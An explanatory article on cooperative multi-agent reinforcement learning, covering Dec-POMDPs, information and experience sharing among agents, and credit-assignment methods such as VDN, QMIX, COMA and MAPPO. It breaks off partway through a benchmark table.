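# Trained Cooperation and Information Sharing in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

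## What separates agents trained to cooperate from agents that only share information?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Applications include warehouse robots, traffic signals and video game units, and the same ideas are now relevant to groups of large language models working on one task. Agents can come to work together in two ways. Developers can train them together for a common result, rewarding them for behaviour that fits with what the others do. Or each agent can act on a policy formed separately and receive information from the others while it acts. Many teams combine the two, and people call both "cooperation".

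### Agents, rewards and policies

An agent observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores what happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Reinforcement learning uses experience to adjust that policy and raise the total reward the agent can expect. The standard model for one agent that sees everything relevant is the Markov decision process. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five items: the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reward for each such step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

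Learning algorithms fall into two broad families. Value-based methods estimate how much reward will follow each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. The best known, Q-learning, stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters directly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

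*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts multi-agent problems by how the agents' rewards are related. In a cooperative problem, all agents share one reward. In a competitive problem, the rewards sum to zero. In a mixed-motive problem, each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests only partly overlap. A shared reward removes the conflict of interest but makes credit assignment hard. The reward depends on the joint policy, which is all the agents' policies taken together, so when one agent acts well and another badly, it does not show which of them earned it.

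### The standard model of a team

The usual model of a team with one reward, whose members each see only part of the situation, is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000, introduced it. In the notation of Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a Dec-POMDP has nine parts:

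- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states, with a probability distribution over the starting state.
- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. A joint action $\mathbf{a}$ contains one action from each agent.
- $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$.
- $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the team reward.
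- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O(\mathbf{a},s',\mathbf{o})$ is the probability that the agents receive the observations $\mathbf{o}$ after $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$.
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ the discount factor. A problem typically needs only one of the two.

In words: at each step all the agents act at once, each knowing only what it has itself seen and done. The world moves on, every agent gets a private observation, and one number scores the team. Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i$ takes its own history $h_i$ of actions and observations and returns an action, or a probability for each action. The joint policy is then a product:

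$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i\in\mathbb{I}} \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$$

Each factor in the product depends on only one agent's history, which makes the team decentralised. The reward does not appear in the product. The learning algorithm uses it during training, but a trained policy runs without it.

Finding the best joint policy is very hard. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, an agent can face 31 different histories, so it has $2^{31}$, or about two billion, deterministic policies, and a pair of such agents has the square of that number. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy over a fixed number of steps is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with two agents. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. The same problem for a single agent with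 a partial view is only PSPACE-complete, so exact algorithms can solve it in exponential time. The extra difficulty arises because the agents must coordinate their actions while the information is split between them.

### Two questions behind one word

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) called agents "cooperative" if they shared information. It compared simulated hunters that chased prey on a grid. Cooperative hunters told each other what they saw, what they had experienced or what they had learned, while independent hunters did not communicate. Only hunters involved in a capture received a reward. A survey that Luke (2003) co-wrote used a looser sense, in which agents try through their interaction to solve tasks jointly or to maximise their utility. Today the word usually refers to the reward. Amato defines cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning as the case where all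 agents share a single reward. Under this definition, agents can count as cooperative without exchanging anything, and Tan's hunters would not count even if they pooled their sightings, because each collects its own rewards.

One difference is how developers trained the agents. They may never have trained them with each other. They may have let them learn side by side as independent learners, each using its own observations and actions and treating its teammates as part of the environment. Or they may have trained them jointly, updating all of them toward one team reward on experience they gathered together, usually with a component that receives information about the whole team.

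Systems also differ in what the agents share, which may be nothing, current observations, records of past experience, policy parameters, or messages whose content the agents choose. The information may be used for learning or for acting in the moment. Hunters that swap experience to learn may act alone afterwards, whereas a robot that reports an obstacle helps its partner immediately. In the most common arrangement in the field, centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm uses information from the whole team, but each agent then acts on what it can see itself.

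Any answer to one question can go with any answer to the other, and researchers have built teams of all six kinds. In the table, "silent" means that the agents send each other nothing, though a central trainer may still see them all. For example, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, asked language models to match each other's choices without messages. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, first presented in 2000, trained silent teams of simulated soccer players with a separate learning process for each player.

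| How developers optimised the agents | Silent | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Never with each other | Language models matching choices (Aharon and colleagues) | AutoGen |
| Side by side, as independent learners | Soccer players (Peshkin and colleagues) | Hunters that exchange sightings, experience or policies (Tan) |
| Jointly, toward one team reward | QMIX | DIAL |

In the AutoGen framework, language-model agents pass messages under a hand-written protocol, and Amato notes that such systems neither learn nor optimise a return. QMIX gives each agent its own action values and, during training only, combines them in a network that estimates the value of the team's joint action. DIAL (Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning) also trains the messages, by sending error signals from the receiving agent back through the channel to the sender.

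### The borderline case

Independent learners that receive a common reward sit almost on the line between the middle row and the bottom one. Peshkin and colleagues proved that, for policy-gradient learning, separate updates and joint updates are the same updates. The argument is short. The gradient method multiplies the reward by the derivative of the logarithm of the joint policy. That policy is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per agent:

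$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_k}\ln\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_k}\sum_i \ln\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i) = \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_k}\ln\pi_k(a_k\mid h_k)$$

Agent $k$'s parameters $\theta_k$ appear in only one term, so the others vanish. The remaining expression depends on agent $k$'s own history and action and the common reward, all available to its separate learning process. A central trainer and a set of separate learners therefore take identical steps if they begin from the same starting point and use the same data.

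The proof holds only if the agents learn simultaneously, and Amato points out that methods with convergence guarantees lose them when agents run different algorithms or update at different times. It also does not cover Q-learning, where it is still unknown when independent learners converge and to what. Still, Amato reports that policy-gradient methods with a central component often perform no better in practice than methods without one, and sometimes perform worse. A team reward and simultaneous learning seem to produce much of the benefit that people credit to the central trainer.

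Parameter sharing also makes the distinction less clear. Agents that all train one network may each learn from their own observations, but Amato classes them as centrally trained because the shared network is a central component.

### A game with two coins

A small game shows what optimisation and communication each contribute. Two agents each flip a fair coin and see only their own. Each then guesses whether the other's coin landed heads or tails, and the team scores 1 if both guesses are correct and 0 otherwise. This is a Dec-POMDP with four equally likely states and a single step.

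If both agents guess each other's coin at random, each is right half the time, independently, and the team wins 1/4 of its rounds. If each agent instead names the face of its own coin, both are right whenever the coins match, so the team wins 1/2 of its rounds. No team can do better without communicating, because an agent's own coin carries no information about the other coin. Each agent is therefore right exactly half the time whatever its policy, and the team cannot win more often than either agent is right. The joint policy improves the team's result by making the agents right in the same rounds, without making either one more accurate.

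The choice has to be a joint one. Naming the opposite of one's own coin works equally well if both agents do it, since they then win whenever the coins differ. But an agent that names its own face, paired with one that names the opposite, never wins. Suppose the agents name their own face with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The team's chance of winning is

$$V = \tfrac14 + \left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

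and the slope of $V$ with respect to $p$ is $q-\tfrac12$. If one agent leans toward naming its own face, the common reward pushes the other the same way. Two learners that follow this slope will, from almost any start, end up sharing one of the two conventions (arbitrary choices that work only if all teammates make them the same way), although nothing in the game favours either.

Next, suppose that each agent sends the other one bit before they answer. Each has privately chosen a code, either 1 for heads or 1 for tails, and uses it for both writing and reading. The team wins every round if the codes match, because both agents decode correctly, and loses every round if they differ, because both decode wrongly. When the codes are chosen at random, the average win rate is again 1/2, but half of these teams always win and the other half never do, whereas a silent team with a convention wins half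 its rounds. Losing a round shows the agents that their codes differ but doesn't fix the problem, because if both switch codes, the codes still differ.

The team always wins when its agents can send messages and have agreed on a code. Communication gives the agents information that no policy without messages could provide, and optimisation, or some other source of agreement, determines how they use it.

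Agents that share all their information must still agree on how to act. Amato notes that if messages are instant, free and noiseless, it is optimal for agents to share all their observations at every step, which turns the team's problem into that of a single decision-maker. Someone must still choose the joint policy. Peshkin and colleagues discuss a game, due to Craig Boutilier, in which both agents see the full state. The first agent picks either a safe branch worth 5 or a risky one. On the risky branch, the team gets 10 if both agents then choose the same action and loses 10 if they do not. When the second agent chooses evenly at random, the risky branch is worth 0 on average, so the first agent does better to take the 5. Neither agent has an observation that the other lacks, but a plan they both follow would help them, as would a message about intentions in a language they both understand.

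Language-model agents start with a shared language. Two of them could win the coin game immediately by writing "heads" or "tails", with no joint training, because each has already learned these words from human text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of how language models can exchange internal representations instead of words, similarly contrasts earlier work on emergent language, which trained small policies and their messages together, with newer methods, which try to align and reuse what large pretrained models already contain.

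Agents with a common background can share conventions without exchanging any information. If two players win only by naming the same number from 1 to 100, random choice succeeds once in a hundred tries, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on games of this kind, including 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. Longer reasoning did not help. One model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, which fails when each player sees a different order. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised agreement to human levels or above. Models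 from the same family matched each other more often than models from different families did, so shared conventions are a safer assumption within a family.

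## What does sharing information gain when each agent learns on its own?

Tan's hunters learned by Q-learning, and the algorithm's update rule shows where a teammate's information can enter. Suppose an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. It first works out its error, the gap between its old estimate and a new one computed from this latest step:

$$\text{error}=r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)$$

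Here $b$ stands for any action the agent could take next. The agent then multiplies the error by a learning rate $\alpha$ and adds the result to the entry for $Q(s,a)$ in its table of values, so $\alpha$ sets how much of the error it corrects in one update. For one agent in a finite Markov decision process, this procedure converges to the best policy. But the proof assumes that the environment stays the same, and teammates that are still learning keep changing it.

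Tan tried three ways for a teammate to share information. The teammate can report what it sees, which changes the state $s$ the agent uses to choose an action. It can pass on steps it has experienced, so the agent makes more updates. It can also send its table of learned values.

### Sharing what an agent sees

The prey in Tan's experiments moved at random. Each hunter saw only a small square of the grid around itself, and its state was the relative position of the nearest prey in view, or a default value if it saw none. Hunters received a small penalty for every move without a capture. Tan measured the average number of steps to a capture, both during training and in later tests where the hunters always took the action with the highest value.

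In the simplest experiment, one hunter had the help of a scout, an agent that moved at random and could not capture prey. At every step, the scout reported its own move and any prey it saw. The hunter knew where the scout had started, so it could track the scout's position and work out where the prey was. For example, if the scout is three cells north of the hunter and the prey is two cells east of the scout, the prey is three cells north and two east of the hunter. The hunter used these reports only when it saw no prey itself. Although the reports gave the hunter more states to learn about, it needed fewer steps to capture prey with a scout than alone, and the gain grew with the distance the scout could see.

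Scouting for each other helped two hunters only when their field of view was large enough. With the smallest field, they did worse in training than independent hunters and no better in the tests. With a medium field, they matched independent hunters in training and beat them in the tests, and with the largest they did better in both. Tan argues that the smallest field gave poor results because a hunter could not stay with a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

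Accurate information can also do harm when the receiver has not yet learned how to use it. Naghizadeh, Gorlatova and colleagues, in *Hurts to Be Too Early*, proved this for a small model. The world is in one of two states, and each of two agents picks one of two actions. Both receive 1 if both pick the action that suits the state, and otherwise both receive 0. Agent 1 always sees the state correctly, while agent 2 sees it correctly with probability $\beta$, which is at least one half. Agent $i$ picks the action that suits its observation with probability $\sigma(\theta_i)=1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$, where $\theta_i$ is the only parameter it learns. The expected reward for a step is

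$$\sigma(\theta_1)\left[\beta\,\sigma(\theta_2)+(1-\beta)\,\sigma(-\theta_2)\right]$$

If agent 1 passes on what it sees, $\beta$ rises to 1. Whether this helps depends on the sign of $\theta_2$. Suppose $\beta=0.7$ without sharing. When $\theta_2=1$, agent 2 picks the right action 59% of the time from its own observations and 73% of the time from agent 1's. When $\theta_2=-1$, the figures are 41% and 27%, because agent 2 has a bad rule and its observation errors had been partly offsetting it.

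Sharing also affects how fast the agents learn. Naghizadeh and colleagues proved that agent 2 always learns better with agent 1's observations, because agent 2 can then connect its own actions with the true state. Agent 1 gains no information by sharing, yet it also learns better whenever $\theta_2$ is not negative. Agent 2 then acts correctly more often, so the common reward more accurately reflects whether agent 1 chose well.

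If $\theta_2$ starts out negative, the agents must weigh an immediate loss from sharing against faster learning. In a version with two episodes, delaying sharing was better for agents that cared little about future rewards. It was also better when agent 2's own observations were close to random, although this is when agent 2 seems to need help most. Sufficiently patient agents should share from the start. In a real problem the agents would not know which parameter values are good, so Naghizadeh and colleagues suggest waiting to share until the parameters are changing only slowly.

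### Sharing experience and policies

In Tan's next experiments, two hunters chased one prey that either could catch alone, and the hunters did not share sensations. One pair used a single table that both hunters updated. Other pairs kept separate tables and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps. In another version, a hunter that caught the prey sent its partner the whole episode (the sequence of states, actions and rewards leading to the capture), which the partner replayed to update its own table.

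All these pairs learned faster than independent hunters, and Tan found no conclusive evidence that one way of sharing between peers was better than another. Novices learned fastest from the episodes of an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey. But independent hunters eventually did just as well. This makes sense because each hunter could do the task alone, and the best move toward a prey in a given position was the same whichever hunter discovered it, so sharing only filled in the table sooner.

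Sharing a whole table also requires a lot of communication when there are many states or frequent exchanges, whereas an episode contains only the steps a hunter took. Episodes also suit agents that differ from each other. Hunters with different fields of view can learn from the same episode, but they cannot average their tables because the tables list different states.

Deep reinforcement learning replaced the tables with neural networks, and researchers returned to experience sharing for tasks with very rare rewards. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent its own policy $\pi_i$ and its own estimate $V_i$ of future reward. For any step from observation $o$ to $o'$, the quantity $A_i=r+\gamma V_i(o')-V_i(o)$ measures how much better the step turned out than agent $i$ would have predicted. Agent $i$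 adjusts its policy to minimise

$$-\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\,A_i(i)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{\pi_i(a_k\mid o_k)}{\pi_k(a_k\mid o_k)}\log\pi_i(a_k\mid o_k)\,A_i(k)$$

where $A_i(k)$ is agent $i$'s assessment of a step that agent $k$ took. Without the sum, this is ordinary independent learning. The sum adds the other agents' steps, with a weight $\lambda$ that the experiments set to 1. The fraction, called an importance weight, corrects for the fact that another policy chose the action, so a step that agent $i$ would almost never take itself counts for little.

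Christianos and colleagues compared this method with independent learners and with agents that all shared one network. They also ran QMIX, MADDPG and ROMA, which train agents jointly. MADDPG trains each agent with a critic, a value estimator that takes every agent's observations and actions as input. ROMA encourages agents to develop different roles. The table gives average final scores but omits ROMA, which scored close to zero on every task.

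| Task | Independent | One network | Shared experience | QMIX | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators that must catch prey together (reward) | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 | 0.05 | 2.04 |
| Foraging on a large grid (share of food collected) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Foraging where all must lift together (share of food collected) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Four warehouse robots (deliveries per episode) | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

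The methods that scored near zero showed no sign of learning the task. Because rewards were so rare, the comparison tests how well agents explore more than how well each method coordinates them once they find a reward.

Here sharing raised both the final scores and the speed of learning. Christianos and colleagues suggest that it keeps the agents improving at a similar pace. When the warehouse robots learn without sharing, one that learns early makes all the deliveries and leaves the others little to learn from. In the predator task, a capable hunter earns no reward if its partner does not yet know how to approach the prey, so it may not learn that its own behaviour was right. Sharing experience reduces these gaps in skill, while separate networks still let the agents take different roles. Sharing did not change the final performance of Tan's two hunters, perhaps because each could succeed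 alone.

Agents can learn better when they share only selected experience. *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2023) tested this with deep Q-learning, in which each agent stores its experience in a buffer and learns from samples of it. Each agent sent the others only the steps with the largest errors, calculated as in the Q-learning update. In the main experiments, agents aimed to share a tenth of all steps. This beat both independent learning and sharing every step. The method assumes that all agents have the same possible observations and actions and that the environment responds to them identically; otherwise one agent's experience would not mean the same thing to another. Christianos and colleagues had seen less benefit from sharing in deep Q-learning, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues suspect this was because the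 agents shared indiscriminately.

In *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*, Dahal and Vaezi (2025) applied selective sharing to mobile-phone base stations trained to limit interference between neighbouring cells. The stations shared 75% less experience but still reached 98% of the spectral efficiency (data carried per unit of bandwidth) that they got from sharing everything.

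Language models can share experience as plain text. In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) trained eight copies of a small language model on puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. The learning algorithm samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the average. Each model learned from eight questions per round. Without sharing, all eight were its own; with sharing, some came from the other models, along with their answers. When half came from others, the models' total reward over training was 1,093, which is 94% higher than the 562 they earned without sharing. When six of the eight came from others, the total was only 946 and performance swung up and down. Amico and colleagues attribute the swings to strong models learning from weak models' answers, and to a decline in the shared pool when models drew heavily on it and contributed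 little.

Sharing may not account for the whole gain. Only the models that shared could discard questions on which every answer had scored the same, since this algorithm learns nothing from them, and replace them with others from a larger pool. The experiment also did not test teamwork, because each model answered its questions alone.

Models from different families also divide text into different tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. This is a problem because computing an importance weight requires the probability the sender gave each token, and the receiver's tokens may not match the sender's. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround that adds up the sender's log-probabilities for each word and divides the sum evenly among the receiver's tokens for that word.

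### When agents need each other

In Tan's last experiments, two hunters each had to be on the prey's cell or next to it to capture it. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters each learned to head straight for a prey. They succeeded only when they happened to choose the same one, and their results kept fluctuating.

Hunters that could also see their partner's position learned more slowly at first than independent hunters, but then overtook them and settled at a level they never reached. Hunters that also told each other what they saw were even slower at first but did best in the end. Knowing the partner's position helped even when there was only one prey, so the hunters could not chase different ones. Tan took this as a sign that the hunters had learned to herd the prey, although he found their movements hard to analyse.

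Learned cooperation and shared information are hard to separate in this experiment. Both hunters received a reward for a capture, and each learned to adjust its policy to succeed alongside the other. They could learn this because they had information about each other. A policy that does not take the partner's position as input cannot respond differently to a near partner and a distant one, however long it trains. Some of the successful hunters got this information by seeing each other, without sending messages.

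The slow start comes from the larger number of states. A hunter that sees two cells in every direction has 26 possible states: 25 positions for the prey, and no prey in view. If it also tracks its partner in the same way, it has $26^2=676$ states and must learn the value of every action in each. Each additional teammate it tracks multiplies the number by 26.

Learning from the whole team's information does not always help, even when the agents can see everything. Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, returned to predators and prey on a grid and varied the agents' speed and stamina. Centralised Q-learning had no consistent advantage over independent Q-learning and often did worse.

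Some agents learn to coordinate without sharing anything. Sekaran and Sen (1994), in *Learning with friends and foes*, had two simulated agents push one block along a straight path to a goal. Each agent chose the strength and angle of its push, and the combined force moved the block. The agents did not know the physics, each other's abilities or that they had a partner. After every push, each received a reward of $50\times1.15^{-\Delta x}$, where $\Delta x$ was the block's horizontal distance from the path, so the reward halved roughly every five units of distance.

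By about 400 trials, the two agents pushing the block reached the goal consistently in all 100 runs. They learned complementary policies, pushing at different angles so that their combined force followed the path. A pair also learned in fewer trials than a single active agent, because two pushes kept the block in a smaller region and left fewer situations to learn about. The same algorithm worked between opponents with different goals. A strong agent learned to overpower a weaker one in 115 trials when the opponent had 30% of its strength, and in 268 trials when the opponent had 50%.

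The block-pushers could do without messages because both perceived how far the block was from the path and received immediate feedback on their combined effect. Tan's independent hunters did not know their partner's position, which mattered for their task.

Physical robots often lack such facts too. Matarić (1997) gave two six-legged robots a box too large for either to push alone. They could feel contact with the box and detect a light at the goal, but could not sense each other or the angle of the box. They pooled their readings by radio, which told them about two points along the box. They took turns choosing both robots' actions, and both judged the result from the pooled readings. They learned to deliver the box in more than 85% of trials, after 7.3 minutes on average. One became a left-pusher and the other a right-pusher.

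Four other robots, which collected pucks, also shared rewards. Matarić wanted them to give way to each other and to announce where they had found pucks. A robot that learns only from its own reward has little reason to do either, since giving way delays its own success and an announcement helps only the others. Matarić therefore had the robots broadcast their current behaviour and reward to nearby robots. When one robot gave way and the other reached its goal, both received credit, and other robots nearby could imitate what had worked. All four robots learned to do both in more than 90% of trials, taking 20 to 25 minutes on average.

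## How does training on a team reward produce cooperation?

With a team reward, Matarić's puck collectors would have had a reason to give way without broadcasting their rewards to each other. But a team reward does not show which agent's action helped. The main joint training methods differ in how they assign credit to each agent, and most use information during training that the agents will not have when they act.

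### Training together and acting alone

Centralised training with decentralised execution usually takes place in a simulator, where a program can record everything. In Amato's account, it repeats these steps:

1. Each agent picks an action based on its own history of observations and actions, with some randomness so that it tries alternatives.
2. The simulator carries out the joint action, gives each agent its next observation and returns one team reward.
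3. The trainer records every agent's history, action and observation along with the reward, and often the true state of the simulated world.
4. The trainer uses this record to estimate how good the joint action was, and adjusts the agents' networks.

After training, developers discard the component that estimated the team's value. Each agent keeps a network that takes only its own history as input. Because the agents already act on local information during training, they learn policies they can carry out alone. Amato traces the idea to 1950s research on team decisions, in which researchers worked out a solution for the whole team and then gave each member its part.

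A trained team can coordinate without communicating because, as in the coin game, the team reward leads the agents to learn a shared convention. For example, two warehouse robots that often meet in a passage too narrow for both may learn that the northbound one goes first. Each robot then needs to know only its own direction to decide whether to go or wait. However, it still cannot find out that a shelf has moved if only its partner has seen the change.

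### Splitting one reward among the agents

Suppose two agents can each work or rest in every round. Agent 1's work adds 3 to the team reward and agent 2's work adds 1, so agent 2 should always work. But suppose agent 2 worked mostly early in training, when agent 1 worked in 10% of rounds, and rested mostly later, when agent 1 worked in 90%. If agent 2 averages the rewards that followed each action, it gets about 1.3 for working and 2.7 for resting, so it learns to rest. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call such rewards spurious because they come from teammates' behaviour that the agent did not observe.

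Their method, known as VDN, gives each agent its own action values and treats the team's value as the sum:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\approx\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

The trainer compares this sum with a target made from the team reward and the best values at the next step, $y=r+\gamma\sum_i\max_{a_i'}Q_i(h_i',a_i')$. It then adjusts all the agents' networks to reduce the squared error $(y-\sum_i Q_i)^2$. In the example, the team earns 3 more points when agent 1 works, whatever agent 2 does, so $Q_1$ comes to account for those 3 points and $Q_2$ for the 1 point that agent 2's work adds. Fitting the sum to the data produces this split, so nobody has to design individual rewards. Amato points out that a single $Q_i$ is therefore not a forecast of any particular return and can take arbitrary values within the sum.

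The sum also makes it easy to choose actions. Each term depends on only one agent's action, so the total is highest when each agent picks its own highest-valued action. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions, but they can find the best one by comparing 50 values, five per agent.

A sum of per-agent values cannot represent a reward that requires two agents to act together. Suppose the team earns 1 if both agents lift a box and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, the best-fitting sum predicts 0.75 when both lift, 0.25 when only one does and −0.25 when neither does. Both agents would still choose to lift, but the estimates are wrong, and in a longer task the errors would carry over into the training targets for earlier steps.

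*QMIX* (2018) replaced the sum with a neural network that mixes the agents' values into a team value $Q_{tot}$, subject to one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\geq 0\quad\text{for every agent } i$$

Raising one agent's value can then never lower the team's. So whatever its teammates do, no action gives a higher $Q_{tot}$ than the one with the agent's highest $Q_i$. When each agent picks that action, their joint action maximizes $Q_{tot}$. In the box example, each agent can assign 1 to lifting and 0 to not lifting, and the mixture $\max(0,\,Q_1+Q_2-1)$ gives the right reward in all four cases.

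QMIX enforces the condition by keeping the weights of the mixing network non-negative. A second network generates those weights from the true state of the world, so the team's value can rise or fall with the state. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer paper on the method, likens the mixing network to a manager that coordinates learning. The mixing network needs only the agents' action values and sends back the gradients that adjust their networks. The condition rules out tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment.

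### Judging one agent's action

With a team reward, policy-gradient methods also reinforce an agent's unhelpful actions when its teammates do well. One older remedy is the difference reward, which is the team reward minus the reward the team would have received without the agent. But computing it requires a model of the environment that can predict that second reward.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, which makes a similar comparison with a learned critic. The critic estimates the value $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ of a joint action, and agent $i$ learns from the advantage

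$$A_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q(\mathbf{h},a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. The subtracted sum, called the baseline, is the value to expect if the teammates did exactly the same and agent $i$ chose again from its current policy.

For example, suppose a soccer player shoots while a teammate runs into space. For the same run by the teammate, the critic assigns a value of 4 to the shot, 10 to a pass and 6 to keeping the ball. The player's policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, respectively. The baseline is then $0.5\times4+0.2\times10+0.3\times6=5.8$, and the shot has an advantage of $4-5.8=-1.8$.

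The teammate's advantage comes from the same critic. If the teammate had stood still while the player shot, the value would have been 1. The teammate runs half the time, so its baseline is 2.5 and the run has an advantage of $+1.5$. After this round, the shot becomes less likely and the run more likely, although both players received the same team reward.

MAPPO does without a separate baseline for each agent. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, adapted it from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for single agents. A shared critic $V$ takes team-wide information as input and predicts future reward. In Amato's formulation, every agent then learns from the same advantage:

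$$A=r+\gamma V(\mathbf{h}')-V(\mathbf{h})$$

In the soccer example, any one round would make the shot and the run both more likely or both less likely. Their probabilities separate only over many rounds, because running precedes good results more often than shooting does.

PPO also limits how far each update can change a policy. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of the chosen action under agent $i$'s new policy, divided by its probability under the old one. Agent $i$ maximises

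$$\min\big(\rho_i A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio within the stated limits. If $\epsilon=0.2$ and a good action had a probability of 0.5, raising it beyond 0.6 brings no further gain in that update.

Independent PPO (IPPO) uses the same rule, but each agent's critic takes only that agent's history as input. MAPPO and IPPO therefore differ only in the information the critic receives during training, so comparing them is a direct test of how much that information helps.

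### Idle teammates and free riders

One agent may end up doing nothing even if all the agents receive the same reward. Sunehag and colleagues describe two soccer players who learn from the number of goals their team scores. If one becomes the better scorer, the other's shots lead to worse results on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and stops improving. A single controller for both agents can have the same problem. On simple two-player tasks, such a controller learned to use one agent and leave the other idle, because the second agent's exploration interfered with what the first had learned.

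VDN did much better on these tasks than either the single controller or independent learners. Sunehag and colleagues also had the agents share network weights. This helps because agents with the same network behave alike in the same situation, so one cannot be idle where the other would be active. For tasks that need different roles, the researchers added a label to each agent's input.

Free-riding looks similar but has another cause: an agent that pays for its own effort and receives only part of the benefit may do better by leaving the work to others. Zhao, Tang and colleagues, in *Sharing is Not Needed*, studied this with simulated predators that used MADDPG to learn to hunt one prey. Each predator paid a cost in proportion to the force it used to move. A collision counted as a bite, and one bite in five killed the prey. The predators then divided a fixed reward, with each one's share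 proportional to

$$(d_i+1-k)^{-s}$$

where $d_i$ is the predator's distance from the kill, $k$ is the minimum distance between two agents and $s$ measures selfishness. At $s=0$, all predators get equal shares. At $s=2$, a predator one unit beyond the minimum distance gets a quarter as much as one at the minimum. At very high values, the killer takes everything.

Predators that shared rewards equally almost stopped moving once movement carried even a small penalty, and soon caught nothing. Selfish predators kept hunting at the highest penalty tested. They also caught more prey as their group grew, while the sharing groups did not improve. In another test, Zhao and colleagues took predators that had learned to hunt together for individual rewards and trained them for another 60,000 episodes with shared rewards, and their performance fell significantly.

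Suppose a kill earns a reward of 10, and a predator can raise the chance of a kill by ten percentage points if it takes a penalty of 0.5 for the extra effort. The group gains 1 on average, or 0.5 after the penalty. But if four predators split the reward equally, the one making the effort gets only 0.25 of that gain and loses 0.25 overall.

These predators shared the rewards of hunting, but each bore its own movement penalties, so they did not have a single team reward in the Dec-POMDP sense. If the common reward had also subtracted everyone's movement penalties, joining the hunt would have increased each predator's reward. Better credit assignment can help an idle soccer player, but it would not change the incentives of a predator that gets more reward by staying put.

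### How much does the central trainer add?

The early papers on VDN and COMA reported clear gains over independent learners or earlier actor-critic methods. Most later tests used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle against scripted enemies. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that IPPO matched or outperformed the best joint methods on this benchmark with little tuning.

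*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks. The table gives the best average score that each of five algorithms reached on six of the tasks. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Independent Q-learning | QMIX | COMA | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
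| Guiding a partner to a landmark | −18.36 | −11.56 | −30.40 | −13.10 | −10.68 |
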